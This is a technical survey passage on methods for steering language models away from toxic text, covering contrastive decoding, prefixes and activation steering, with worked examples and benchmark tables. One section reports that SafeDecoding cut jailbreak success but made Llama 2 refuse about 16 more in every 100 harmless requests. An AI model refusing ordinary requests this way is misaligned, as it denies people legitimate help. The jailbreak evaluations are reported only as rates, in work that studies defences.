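Suppose a story has reached a point where the next word is an insult, "hand" or "coat", and the three models give these probabilities:

| Next word | Base model | Expert | Anti-expert | Expert ÷ anti-expert | Result at α = 1 | Result at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
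| Insult | 50% | 20% | 60% | 1/3 | 14.3% | 2.7% |
| "hand" | 30% | 40% | 20% | 2 | 51.4% | 58.4% |
| "coat" | 20% | 40% | 20% | 2 | 34.3% | 38.9% |

At $\alpha = 1$, the insult's weight is 0.50 × 1/3, or about 0.167. The weights of "hand" and "coat" are 0.60 and 0.40. Dividing each weight by their total of 1.167 gives the percentages in the table. At $\alpha = 2$, squaring the ratios gives 1/9 and 4, and the insult's probability falls to 2.7%.

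In this example, each additional unit of $\alpha$ divides the odds of the insult by six, so they fall from 1 to 1 to 1 to 6, then 1 to 36, then 1 to 216. No finite change to the logits can bring them to zero. "Hand" stays one and a half times as likely as "coat", as in the base model, because the two guides together shift both words' logits by the same amount.

GeDi would be gentler than DExperts at the same nominal strength. If its class-conditional model gave the same probabilities as the expert and anti-expert, and the earlier words didn't favor either class, the insult's probability would fall to 27% at $\omega = 1$ and 12% at $\omega = 2$. GeDi multiplies by a probability, which can't exceed 1, while DExperts multiplies by a ratio that has no upper limit and so can promote a token as well as demote it.

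That lack of a limit creates a problem with rare tokens. If the expert gives a garbled token a probability of one in a million and the anti-expert gives it one in a billion, the ratio is 1,000, although neither estimate is reliable. DExperts therefore uses nucleus sampling to narrow the base model's candidate tokens first, and reweights only those that remain. If all of them are offensive, DExperts still has to choose one.

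Liu and colleagues also tested a version without a separate expert, using the base model in its place alongside the anti-expert. In their experiment, this version was less effective and its texts were more repetitive. It changes the weights to $P_{\text{base}}^{\,1+\alpha} / P_{\text{anti-expert}}^{\,\alpha}$. In the example, the insult would then remain at 28% at $\alpha = 2$. Raising the base probabilities to the third power would also exaggerate the base model's existing preferences, making "hand" more than three times as likely as "coat".

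### How the methods compare

A method that made the model write gibberish would score well on toxicity, so researchers also measure fluency, usually by perplexity. Perplexity is a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, often a larger one than the model that wrote it. If the judging model gives the actual tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the probabilities $p(x_1), \dots, p(x_n)$ in their contexts, then

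$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_i)\right)$$

A perplexity of 25 means the judging model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens. Higher values usually mean less fluent text.

Liu and colleagues compared several methods on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with 25 continuations per prompt. They used GPT-2 Large as the base model and set $\alpha$ to 2 for DExperts. They tested PPLM on only 1,000 of the prompts because it was slow.

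| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unsteered | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 33 |
| The expert on its own | 0.485 | 0.464 | 41 |
| GPT-2 with further training on non-toxic web text | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52 |
| DExperts, small guides | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38 |
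| DExperts, large guides | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32 |

With large guide models, DExperts reduced the toxicity probability from 0.520 to 0.128, meaning that about one in eight non-toxic prompts still led to at least one toxic continuation in 25. Perplexity rose from 25 to 32. PPLM, whose results vary widely between studies, barely reduced toxicity here.

Generating text from the expert alone only reduced the toxicity probability to 0.464, although Liu and colleagues had trained it on about 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked as toxic. Most of the benefit of DExperts must therefore come from the contrast between the two guides. This fits the film-review example, since a model trained on online comments learns to write like an online commenter, and subtracting the predictions of a second model trained on such comments removes much of that style.

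The perplexity of 60 that Liu and colleagues measured for GeDi conflicts with Krause and colleagues' claim that their method made GPT-2 less toxic without reducing the quality of its writing. Some of the conflict may come from how the two teams chose tokens. Krause and colleagues always took the most probable token after penalizing repetition, while Liu and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which more often picks less likely tokens.

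Liu and colleagues also asked people to compare pairs of continuations for 120 of the prompts. The raters found DExperts as fluent as unsteered GPT-2, and they chose the DExperts text as the less toxic one 10% more often than the reverse. That difference looks modest beside the fourfold fall in toxicity probability, which depends on the worst of 25 continuations. The raters instead saw continuations drawn at random, most of which are harmless with or without steering. In a 2026 replication by Surana and colleagues, no DExperts output had a toxicity score of 0.5 or more.

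The guides need little training data. With about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training on one graphics processor, DExperts reduced toxicity to about GeDi's level. A developer could therefore build an anti-expert for a particular kind of abuse, such as abuse aimed at one profession, from examples a few people could collect in a week.

DExperts can also steer a model that the operator can't inspect, as long as its owner reveals the token probabilities. In 2021 OpenAI's service showed the 100 most likely tokens at each step for GPT-3. Liu and colleagues used guides based on GPT-2 to reweight those tokens for Ada, a version of GPT-3, and the toxicity probability fell from 0.515 to 0.111. This worked because the guides and Ada divided text into tokens the same way. A developer who switches to a model with a different vocabulary usually has to train new guides.

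### Predicting how the text will end

DExperts compares how well each candidate fits toxic and non-toxic writing at that point in the text. But a harmless word can commit the model to an offensive sentence, so it would help to know how the text is likely to end. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, trained a classifier to predict from an unfinished text whether the finished text will have a wanted attribute. They cut each training text off after every token and gave all the fragments the label of the complete text. FUDGE then multiplies the base model's probability for each candidate by the classifier's prediction:

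$$P(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1}, a) \propto P(a \mid x_{1:i})\; P(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})$$

With a perfect classifier, this would be an exact solution. To turn each step's weights into probabilities, FUDGE divides them by $P(a \mid x_{1:i-1})$, the classifier's prediction at the previous step. When the steps are multiplied together, each prediction cancels with the next divisor, and the probability of a complete text $X$ becomes

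$$P(X \mid a) = \frac{P(X)\,P(a \mid X)}{P(a)}$$

If $a$ means "non-toxic", a perfect classifier would set $P(a \mid X)$ to zero for any toxic text, so FUDGE would never write one. Real classifiers make mistakes, especially when they have to judge from a few opening words. To save time, FUDGE also considers only the base model's 200 most likely tokens at each step. Yang and Klein therefore say they can't guarantee the attribute in every output.

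The FUDGE paper doesn't test the method on toxicity. One of its tests was to complete rhyming couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets, which requires planning several words ahead. By an automatic check of metre, rhyme and sentence ending, FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time, while PPLM and unsteered GPT-2 never did. Shakespeare's own lines passed only 45% of the time, so the closeness of the two scores mostly reflects the limits of the check. Still, the experiment suggests that predicting the ending helps when the attribute belongs to the whole text, as it does in an insult that builds up over a sentence.

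Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, proposed a similar method, RAD, that uses a graded score instead of a yes-or-no prediction. A small reward model rates the text from 0 to 1 with each of the most likely next tokens added. RAD multiplies each rating $\rho$ by a strength $\beta$ and adds it to the logit:

$$P_{\text{new}} = \text{softmax}(z + \beta\rho)$$

RAD thus multiplies each token's weight by $e^{\beta\rho}$. At $\beta = 100$, a token rated only 0.05 higher than another gains a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, over the other. Like FUDGE's classifier, the reward model learns to predict the rating of the complete text from an unfinished one. It also reuses its earlier calculations as the text grows, so RAD added only about 3% to the computation of a language model with 65 billion parameters.

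Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, gave a mathematical justification for adding a multiple of the reward to the logits. Suppose a developer wants the next token to have a high expected reward but also wants the new probabilities $p$ to stay close to the base model's probabilities $\pi$. One way to express this is to maximise

$$\sum_i p_i r_i - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi)$$

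where $r_i$ is the reward for token $i$ and KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The solution is $p_i \propto \pi_i e^{\beta r_i}$, the same formula as RAD's. No other way of reweighting the tokens gets more expected reward for the same departure from the base model. The proof covers a single step, so it doesn't guarantee the best complete text, and it is only as good as the reward. A reward model that overlooks polite insults will leave them in place however well the formula balances the two aims.

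Deng and Raffel rescored the outputs of earlier methods to account for changes in Perspective API. In their results, which Ko and colleagues reproduce, rescoring lowered the toxicity probability of DExperts from 0.128 to 0.021 and that of GeDi from 0.217 to 0.055. When Ko and colleagues ran RAD on GPT-2 Large, its toxicity probability was 0.033 at $\beta = 100$ and 0.012 at $\beta = 500$, so even at the higher setting its advantage over the rescored DExperts is modest.

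### Current models

The model being steered can sometimes serve as its own classifier. Ko and colleagues ran two million labelled comments through a language model, recorded its internal representation of each, and calculated the boundary that best separated toxic comments from non-toxic ones. Their method, SASA, calculates which side of this boundary the text would fall on with each candidate token, and how far from it. It converts these distances into rewards and applies the formula above.

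Ko and colleagues tested SASA on about 1,200 prompts that had caused every unsteered model in the original RealToxicityPrompts study to write highly toxic text. With the version of Llama 2 without safety training, the toxicity probability fell from 0.974 to 0.447. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a later model that Meta trained to follow instructions, it fell from 0.892 to 0.171. They suggest that this training gave the later model a clearer internal representation of toxicity. That is plausible, but the two models differ in many other ways.

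They also added a filter of 403 banned words to SASA, which lowered Llama 2's expected maximum toxicity from 0.426 to 0.178. This was a much larger effect than Gehman and colleagues had found for a filter alone on GPT-2. But perplexity rose from 7 to 20. Many of these prompts contain swearing, so a model that can't swear often has to continue them unnaturally.

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, tested RAD and SASA on newer models with almost the same set of hard prompts. The table shows the toxicity probability for GPT-2 Large and for Qwen3-4B, a small open model that Alibaba released in 2025. They drew 25 continuations per prompt at a temperature of 1.0 but three at 0.1, so the results at the two temperatures aren't directly comparable.

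| Method | GPT-2, temperature 1.0 | Qwen3-4B, temperature 1.0 | GPT-2, temperature 0.1 | Qwen3-4B, temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.991 | 0.637 | 0.639 | 0.295 |
| RAD, β = 100 | 0.226 | 0.492 | 0.046 | 0.054 |
| SASA, β = 100 | 0.443 | 0.595 | 0.621 | 0.289 |

SASA made almost no difference at the lower temperature. Saglam and Kalogerias explain that a low temperature concentrates nearly all the probability on one token, so SASA's adjustment is too small to shift much of it to other tokens. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about seven times as likely at a temperature of 1.0, but almost 500 million times as likely at 0.1. Temperature can't be the whole explanation, though, because SASA also did little for Qwen3-4B at 1.0. RAD was also much less effective on Qwen3-4B than on GPT-2 at that temperature, so a good result on GPT-2 is weak evidence that a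 method will work on a newer model.

The older methods also ranked in the opposite order from the 2021 comparison. On GPT-2 at a temperature of 0.1, the toxicity probability was 0.562 with DExperts and 0.250 with GeDi. These prompts are far more provocative than the ones Liu and colleagues used, and DExperts can choose only from the base model's nucleus, which leaves few alternatives when offensive words fill it.

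Saglam and Kalogerias propose TIDE, which slightly alters the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model rather than adjusting token probabilities directly. It has Perspective API score trial continuations and repeats the process until the score is below 0.5. At a temperature of 1.0, TIDE brought the toxicity probability to zero on both models. This result is less impressive because TIDE keeps adjusting until it satisfies the same tool that then judges the output. On GPT-2 at the lower temperature, Perspective API gave TIDE an expected maximum toxicity of 0.156, against 0.209 for RAD at similar perplexity. The open classifier Detoxify scored the same texts almost equally, at 0.114 for TIDE and 0.121 for RAD. On Qwen3-4B, TIDE kept a large lead under Detoxify as well.

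*Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), lists 16 methods that use the approach behind DExperts, which it calls "contrastive decoding". Most of the later ones aim to reduce factual errors or make models describe images more accurately. Some use a single model and contrast the predictions of its different layers, which are the successive stages of calculation it goes through for each token.

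Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DSCD*, applied this idea to unsafe text. A model normally predicts the next token only from its last layer, but the same final calculation can turn any layer's numbers into a prediction. DSCD uses this to pick out three layers besides the last:

- **The "toxic" layer** is the one where the model's internal numbers differ most between a safe and an unsafe response.
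- **The "safety" layer** is the one whose prediction differs most from the toxic layer's.
- **The "hallucination" layer** is the one whose prediction differs most from the last layer's.

If $q_T$, $q_S$, $q_H$ and $q_E$ are the probabilities from the toxic, safety, hallucination and last layers, DSCD weights each sufficiently likely token by

$$\frac{q_E}{q_H - q_S + q_T}$$

The denominator of this fraction serves as the anti-expert. The justification is weaker than for DExperts, because the "safety" layer is defined only as the layer least like the toxic one, which does not guarantee that it is safe. As written, the denominator can also be negative, so an implementation needs an extra rule for those tokens.

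DSCD still helped in tests with requests designed to draw out harmful answers. The average share of safe responses rose from 42% to 58% for Qwen2-7B-Instruct and from 58% to 66% for the chat version of Llama 2. These tests cover dangerous instructions as well as abuse, so the results can't be compared with toxicity probabilities. Dong and colleagues also combined DSCD with DINM, a method that edits the weights of the toxic layer. DINM alone raised Llama 2's average share of safe responses to 95%, and adding DSCD raised it to 99%, although the text became less fluent.

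Steering a chat model too strongly can make it refuse harmless requests. Dong and colleagues compared DSCD with SafeDecoding, which guides the model with an expert model trained to give safe responses. On one set of prompts written to get around Llama 2's safety training, SafeDecoding reduced the share of successful attacks from 18% to 4%, and DSCD reduced it to 10%. But on AlpacaEval, a set of mostly ordinary requests, the success rate measured by the same test fell from 94% to 78% with SafeDecoding and to 92% with DSCD. For ordinary requests, "success" probably means that the model answered. If so, SafeDecoding made it refuse about 16 more of every 100 harmless requests.

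## Steering with prefixes

A developer can also steer a model by putting a prefix before the user's text, and researchers have tried three kinds. A label is a special token that the model learned during training to associate with toxic or non-toxic text. A written instruction is ordinary language, such as a request to be respectful. A trained vector is a list of numbers that an algorithm adjusts until the model writes as intended, and it doesn't have to match a real word.

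### Labels learned in training

Gehman and colleagues further trained GPT-2 on about 150,000 web documents, each starting with a label that marked it as toxic or non-toxic. They then put the non-toxic label before every test prompt. The toxicity probability fell only from 0.48 to 0.44 on non-toxic prompts, and from 0.88 to 0.84 on toxic ones. Training GPT-2 on non-toxic documents alone, with no labels, lowered the two figures much further, to 0.23 and 0.59.

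The label had more effect when GPT-2 wrote without a prompt, cutting the toxicity probability by about a fifth, from 0.33 to 0.26, compared with a twelfth on non-toxic prompts. CTRL, which was trained from the start with labels for the source of each document, shows a similar pattern. With its Wikipedia label and no prompt, CTRL's texts were clearly less toxic than those of the other models, but with a prompt they were nearly as toxic as the others. The dozen or so tokens of a prompt probably give the model much more information about what comes next than the label's single token.

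### Telling a base model not to offend

Written instructions need no training, so they are the easiest method to try. *PREADD* (Pei, Yang and Klein, 2023) tested one on OPT-6.7B, a base model with 6.7 billion parameters, by putting a sentence before each prompt stating that the text below contained no negative stereotypes, threats, sexually explicit content or profanity. The instruction raised the model's average toxicity score from 0.152 to 0.200 on 1,000 random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and from 0.375 to 0.441 on the dataset's 1,000 most toxic prompts. It also made another base model, GPT-J-6B, more toxic on the toxic prompts, though by less.

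Part of the reason is that a base model only continues text, so it continues the instruction as if it were the opening of a document. A denial also suggests the topic it denies. Schick and colleagues give the example of a passage introduced with "The following text is not racist". A reader would expect something that people might mistake for racism, or at least something connected with it, and would be surprised to read that the sun is shining. A model trained on human writing learns the same pattern, so words connected with racism become more likely. Schick and colleagues add that language models of the time often handled negation badly.

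If a denial suggests its topic, a positively worded instruction should do less harm. *UNIDETOX* (Lu, Isonuma and colleagues, 2025) tries two "safety preprompts" that are worded more positively. The short one asks for text that is "respectful, neutral, and safe" and free of harmful or biased content. The long one also lists things to avoid, including racist, sexist and illegal content. Lu and colleagues tested both on four base models released between 2019 and 2023, using ToxiGen prompts about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. The table shows the toxicity probability according to Perspective API. For comparison, it includes DExperts with only an anti-expert, and Lu and colleagues' own method, which trains each model further on text that GPT-2 wrote while being steered away from a toxic copy of itself.

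| Base model | No steering | Short preprompt | Long preprompt | DExperts, anti-expert only | UniDetox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

The preprompts made no clear difference to Falcon or Llama 2, since repeated runs of the same test varied by 0.01 or 0.02. They did help OPT-6.7B, which Pei and colleagues had made worse with their denial. The two teams used different prompts and measures, but the contrast suggests that wording matters a great deal. On GPT-2 and OPT, the long preprompt did worse than the short one, as one would expect if naming an offence makes a model more likely to produce it. The preprompts also made the writing more repetitive. With Llama 2, the ratio of distinct word pairs to text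 length fell from 0.42 to 0.29 with the short preprompt and to 0.17 with the long one.

DExperts did little to detoxify GPT-2 in this comparison, probably because Lu and colleagues ran it at a strength of only 0.1, compared with 1.5 or more on the other models. They used such a low strength on GPT-2 to stay within their cap on the rise in perplexity.

### Models trained to follow instructions

Lu and colleagues suspect that the preprompts failed because base models can't interpret them, so they repeated the test on the chat version of Llama 2, this time scoring the outputs with Detoxify. A safety preprompt lowered the outputs' toxicity probability from 0.39 to 0.32 on the prompts about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. On prompts about disability, it stayed at about 0.26.

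Kini and colleagues found larger effects in some newer models. They ran their test of toxic prompts with three system prompts: one neutral, one prohibiting toxic language and one encouraging it. The table gives the per-output rate for five chat models and three reasoning models.

| Model | Neutral | Toxicity prohibited | Toxicity encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.2% | 1.0% | 3.8% |
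| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 7.0% | 1.0% | 19.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 7.3% | 6.6% | 28.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 21.3% | 10.2% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.3% | 21.5% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking (reasoning) | 33.3% | 12.1% | 28.6% |
| s1.1-1.5B (reasoning) | 39.4% | 40.5% | 45.1% |
| s1.1-14B (reasoning) | 44.8% | 38.4% | 67.3% |

All five chat models produced fewer toxic outputs when the system prompt prohibited them, but some improved much more than others. Qwen3-4B-Instruct produced a seventh as many toxic outputs as before, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still produced three-quarters as many. A developer therefore can't assume that an instruction that works on one chat model will work as well on another.

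The prohibition had little or no effect on the s1.1 models, which are Qwen2.5 chat models further trained on worked examples of reasoning. Kini and colleagues conclude that this training weakened the models' response to the system prompt. Qwen3-4B-Thinking was instead trained to reason with rewards for good answers, and its rate still fell by almost two-thirds. A developer who relies on a system prompt should therefore test it again after any further training, even training unrelated to safety.

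Most of the models that responded to the prohibition also responded to encouragement. The rate for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct more than tripled. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was an exception. Its rate barely rose, presumably because of its safety training. With the other chat models, the protection depends heavily on who writes the system prompt.

### Asking for toxic text and then avoiding it

Because mentioning offensive language makes a base model more likely to produce it, a developer can use a prefix to find out which words to avoid. Schick and colleagues' self-debiasing does this by running the model at least twice for each new token. One run uses the user's text $x$ as it stands. The other puts a prefix in front of it, such as "The following text contains" followed by a description of toxic language. For each candidate word $w$, the software calculates the difference between the two probabilities:

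$$\Delta(w) = p(w \mid x) - p(w \mid \text{prefix}, x)$$

If $\Delta(w)$ is negative, the prefix has made the word more likely, which suggests that the word is toxic in this context. The software then reduces the word's weight:

$$p_{\text{new}}(w) \propto p(w \mid x) \times \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Delta(w) \ge 0 \\ e^{\lambda \Delta(w)} & \text{if } \Delta(w) < 0 \end{cases}$$

The steering strength is $\lambda$. Words that the prefix makes less likely keep their weights, so their probabilities stay in the same proportion to one another, but a direct instruction can shift the probability of every word. In their experiments, Schick and colleagues never multiplied a word's weight by less than 0.01, because a probability of zero could have made the perplexity infinite.

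PREADD, the method that Pei and colleagues propose, compares the same two runs but works with the ratio of the probabilities instead of their difference:

$$P_{\text{new}}(w) \propto P(w \mid \text{prefix}, x)^{\alpha}\; P(w \mid x)^{1-\alpha}$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives ordinary prompting, and $\alpha = 0$ gives the unsteered model. Values above 1 exaggerate the effect of the prefix. Negative values reverse it, which is what a developer wants when the prefix asks for toxic text. At $\alpha = -1$, the setting that Pei and colleagues used, the formula becomes

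$$P_{\text{new}}(w) \propto \frac{P(w \mid x)^2}{P(w \mid \text{prefix}, x)}$$

This is the formula for DExperts without an expert, at a strength of 1. The model with the toxic prefix replaces the anti-expert, so nobody has to train one.

Suppose again that the next word is "hand", "coat" or an insult, and that a toxic prefix raises the insult's probability from 50% to 70%.

| Next word | Without prefix | With toxic prefix | Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | PREADD, α = −1 |
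|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 50% | 70% | 12% | 30% |
| "hand" | 30% | 18% | 53% | 42% |
| "coat" | 20% | 12% | 35% | 28% |

For self-debiasing, the insult's $\Delta$ is −0.2, so its weight is $0.5 \times e^{-2}$, or about 0.07. The words "hand" and "coat" keep their weights of 0.3 and 0.2. For PREADD, the insult's weight is $0.5^2/0.7$, or about 0.36, compared with 0.50 for "hand" and 0.33 for "coat".

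Self-debiasing is stronger than PREADD here, but weaker for rare words. If the prefix raises a slur's probability from 0.01% to 0.1%, the difference is so small that self-debiasing lowers the slur's weight by only about 9%, even at $\lambda = 100$, while PREADD divides it by ten. This matters less when the software looks for the most probable text, as it did in Schick and colleagues' experiments, than when it draws tokens at random.

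They tested self-debiasing on GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, with the 1,225 prompts that had led every unsteered model in Gehman and colleagues' study to produce toxic text. With one continuation per prompt, the share of toxic continuations fell from 61.1% to 45.7% at $\lambda = 10$ and to 29.5% at $\lambda = 100$. Perplexity on Wikipedia articles rose from 17.5 to 21.4 at $\lambda = 100$, although crowdworkers rated the steered text as slightly more fluent than the unsteered text. A banned-word filter did about as well as self-debiasing at $\lambda = 10$, with 44.5% of continuations toxic, and combining the two lowered the share to 36.5%.

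In one of the failures that Schick and colleagues print, the prompt broke off in the middle of a death threat. At $\lambda = 10$, the model completed the threat in the same words as without steering. The formula suggests that this happens because a toxic prefix can't make the next word much more likely when the prompt already makes it almost certain, so $\Delta$ is close to zero and the penalty almost disappears. Self-debiasing may therefore be weakest on the prompts that make an offensive ending most likely.

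The method also requires a model that can recognise toxic language. When Schick and colleagues asked models whether a text had a certain attribute, such as containing a threat, the smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance. GPT2-XL was right 73% of the time, and T5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, was right 87% of the time. Exposure to offensive text during training may help. In a separate test of stereotypes, self-debiasing improved RoBERTa, trained partly on web pages, about twice as much as it improved two versions of BERT, trained only on books and Wikipedia. This fits the earlier finding that a model trained on some 4chan text was easier to steer.

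Each description of something to avoid requires another run of the model for every token. The experiments on GPT2-XL used six descriptions at once, so each token took seven runs, including the ordinary one. Full descriptions worked better than single keywords such as "rude" and "hateful". Schick and colleagues warn against using self-debiasing as the only safeguard in a real application.

Pei and colleagues tested PREADD on the same prompts as their failed instruction. Their toxic prefix was nearly the same sentence as that instruction, but it stated that the text below did contain stereotypes, threats and profanity. With this prefix and $\alpha = -1$, OPT-6.7B's average toxicity score fell from 0.152 to 0.134 on random prompts and from 0.375 to 0.299 on toxic ones. FUDGE, which uses a small classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled prompts, reached 0.128 and 0.355. So PREADD did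 about as well as FUDGE on random prompts and clearly better on toxic ones, without any training data.

Pei and colleagues also had people judge 400 continuations of toxic prompts from each version of the model. The raters called 56.0% of the unsteered continuations toxic, and 43.8% with PREADD. This 22% relative reduction is close to the 20% fall in the classifier's score, but it is modest, since more than two in five continuations were still toxic. Fluency dropped from 61.5% to 56.5%, which could be chance.

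A second version of PREADD searches 1,000 toxic sentences for the one most similar to the prompt and uses it as the prefix. This lowered the score on random prompts further, to 0.122, but on toxic prompts it scored 0.326, worse than the fixed sentence. Both versions need the model's probabilities at every step, so a developer can't easily use them on a commercial model whose owner reveals only the finished text.

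### Prefixes made of trained vectors

Because a trained prefix need not match any real words, an algorithm can search for a good one more freely than a person can search for good wording. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, introduced this idea for tasks such as summarising. They kept all the model's weights fixed and trained only a short series of vectors, which the model processes as if they were "virtual tokens" in front of the text. If $\theta$ stands for the fixed weights and $\phi$ for the numbers in the prefix, the training looks for the $\phi$ that makes the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$ of the example texts as probable as possible:

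$$\max_{\phi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(y_i \mid x, y_{<i};\, \theta, \phi)$$

Here $y_{<i}$ means the tokens before $y_i$ in the example. To detoxify a model this way, a developer trains the prefix on non-toxic examples. Li and Liang trained about 0.1% as many parameters as the model has, so one copy of a large model can serve many purposes, each with its own small prefix. The survey *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021) notes that when examples are few, prefix-tuning is more sensitive to its starting values than a prefix of real words is. *LiFi* (2024), which proposes a rival method, describes prefix-tuning as efficient but weak in control.

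Training on non-toxic text alone leaves out half of the available evidence, because the prefix never has to distinguish it from toxic text. In 2022 Qian and colleagues proposed contrastive prefixes, which use both. Qian and Yan (2023), in *Language Model Detoxification in Dialogue with Contextualized Stance Control*, applied the method to a chatbot by training a safe prefix and an unsafe prefix together. The training minimises a weighted sum of two penalties:

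$$\mathcal{L} = 0.8\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{D}}$$

The first penalty, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$, is large when a prefix makes its own kind of text improbable, as in ordinary prefix-tuning. The second, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{D}}$, is large when the two prefixes do not separate safe text from unsafe text. After training, the developer can run the model with the safe prefix alone. This avoids the second run of the model for each token that self-debiasing and PREADD need.

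Qian and Yan wanted to stop chatbots from agreeing with offensive messages, a problem that the usual tests miss. If a chatbot replies "I completely agree" to a racist remark, a classifier that sees only the reply will give it a low score because the words themselves aren't rude. But a prefix that made the model disagree with everything would ruin ordinary conversation. Qian and Yan therefore trained a "meta prefix", which the model combines with the user's message to produce a second prefix suited to that message. The software adds this second prefix to a fixed one that discourages toxic wording. They trained and tested the system on about 2,000 Reddit threads in which people had marked both offensive language and agreement. Compared with ordinary and contrastive prefixes, the system agreed less with offensive messages and changed the replies to harmless messages less.

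Niu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding*, combined trained vectors with the reverse approach. Their method, DetoxiGen, trains 100 virtual tokens on about 160,000 toxic comments, so that the model writes toxic text whenever they stand in front. Niu and colleagues call the model with these tokens the "detoxifier", although on its own it does the opposite. DetoxiGen first narrows the choice with nucleus sampling and then changes the probabilities directly:

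$$P_{\text{new}} = P + \alpha\,(P - P_{\text{toxic}})$$

It replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any above 1 with 1, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Unlike a change to the logits, this can remove a word completely. At $\alpha = 5$, the strength Niu and colleagues chose, a word's probability becomes zero if the toxic prefix makes the word at least 1.2 times as likely. In the example above, the insult would get $0.5 + 5 \times (0.5 - 0.7) = -0.5$, which becomes zero. "Hand" and "coat" would then split the probability 60 to 40.

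Some toxic text still gets through, because the method removes only words that the toxic prefix makes more likely. On 10,000 non-toxic prompts, DetoxiGen lowered GPT-2 Large's toxicity probability from 0.520 to 0.115, while perplexity rose only from 25 to 28. Niu and colleagues report this as clearly better than earlier methods, including DExperts at 0.128. But they used the 2021 figures for those methods, and the rescored figure for DExperts is 0.021. They also tested Llama 2, which came out after Jigsaw updated Perspective API, so they probably scored their own outputs with the newer version. If so, DetoxiGen may be less effective than DExperts.

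DetoxiGen needs almost no extra memory because the ordinary model and the detoxifier share the same weights, though it still runs the model twice per token. When Niu and colleagues instead paired models of different sizes from the same family, toxicity was consistently higher than when they used one model for both roles. Pairing a small detoxifier with a large model would save time, but it was usually less effective than pairing a large detoxifier with a small model.

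## Steering the model's internal activations

Prefixes change a model's input, controlled decoding changes the word probabilities it produces, and activation steering changes the calculation in between. The model represents each token as a list of numbers called activations, with 2,304 numbers in Gemma-2-2B and 4,096 in Llama 3.1-8B. Each layer updates the list, and the last layer's list determines the logits. PPLM also alters some of these numbers, but it needs backward passes through the model for every token. Activation steering usually computes the change beforehand, so applying it takes little more than an addition.

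### Finding and removing a toxic direction

To find the change, a developer typically runs the model on a set of toxic texts and a set of non-toxic ones and records the activations at one layer. The toxic direction is the difference between the two averages:

$$v = \mu_{\text{toxic}} - \mu_{\text{non-toxic}}$$

Each activation can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where $v$ points from typical non-toxic text towards typical toxic text. The toxic and non-toxic examples should be alike in other respects. If most of the toxic examples but few of the non-toxic ones came from arguments about football, $v$ would partly point towards football.

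The simplest way to steer is to subtract a multiple of this direction from the activation $h$ of every token:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha v$$

Projection instead removes a share of whatever toxic component the activation already has:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \beta P h$$

Here $P$ is a matrix that picks out the part of $h$ in the toxic subspace, which consists of one or more toxic directions and all their combinations. Setting $\beta = 1$ removes that part, and setting $\beta = 0.5$ halves it.

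Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the first rose with toxicity while the second depended on the topic.

| Text | Activation | After subtracting 3 from the first number | After projection, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | (4, 2) | (1, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Ordinary | (0.5, 2) | (−2.5, 2) | (0.25, 2) |

Subtraction pushes the ordinary activation to a value that the model may never have met in training, while projection barely moves it.

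In *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) built their toxic subspace from the model's own offensive outputs. They had each model continue 2,000 toxic prompts, scored each continuation for toxicity, then rescored it with each token removed in turn. A token counted as toxic if removing it lowered the score by at least 0.5. For each toxic token, they calculated which small change in the last layer's activation would raise the token's probability fastest. They then extracted the 1,024 directions that best summarised these changes, and $P$ projects onto them.

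On the hard prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, steering the activations this way lowered the average Detoxify score of Mistral-7B, an open base model, from 0.504 to 0.314 at $\beta = 0.5$. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.7 to 9.2, and average accuracy on seven tests of reasoning and knowledge stayed at about 70%. Considerable toxicity remained, but stronger steering would have made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, since perplexity climbed sharply from about $\beta = 0.7$.

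The method barely changed GPT-2 Medium's average score, which went from 0.543 to 0.539. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the small model's limited capacity, but there may be a simpler reason. GPT-2 Medium's activations contain only 1,024 numbers, so 1,024 separate directions would span the whole space. At the strength they used, the formula would then shrink every activation by a tenth without removing toxicity in particular.

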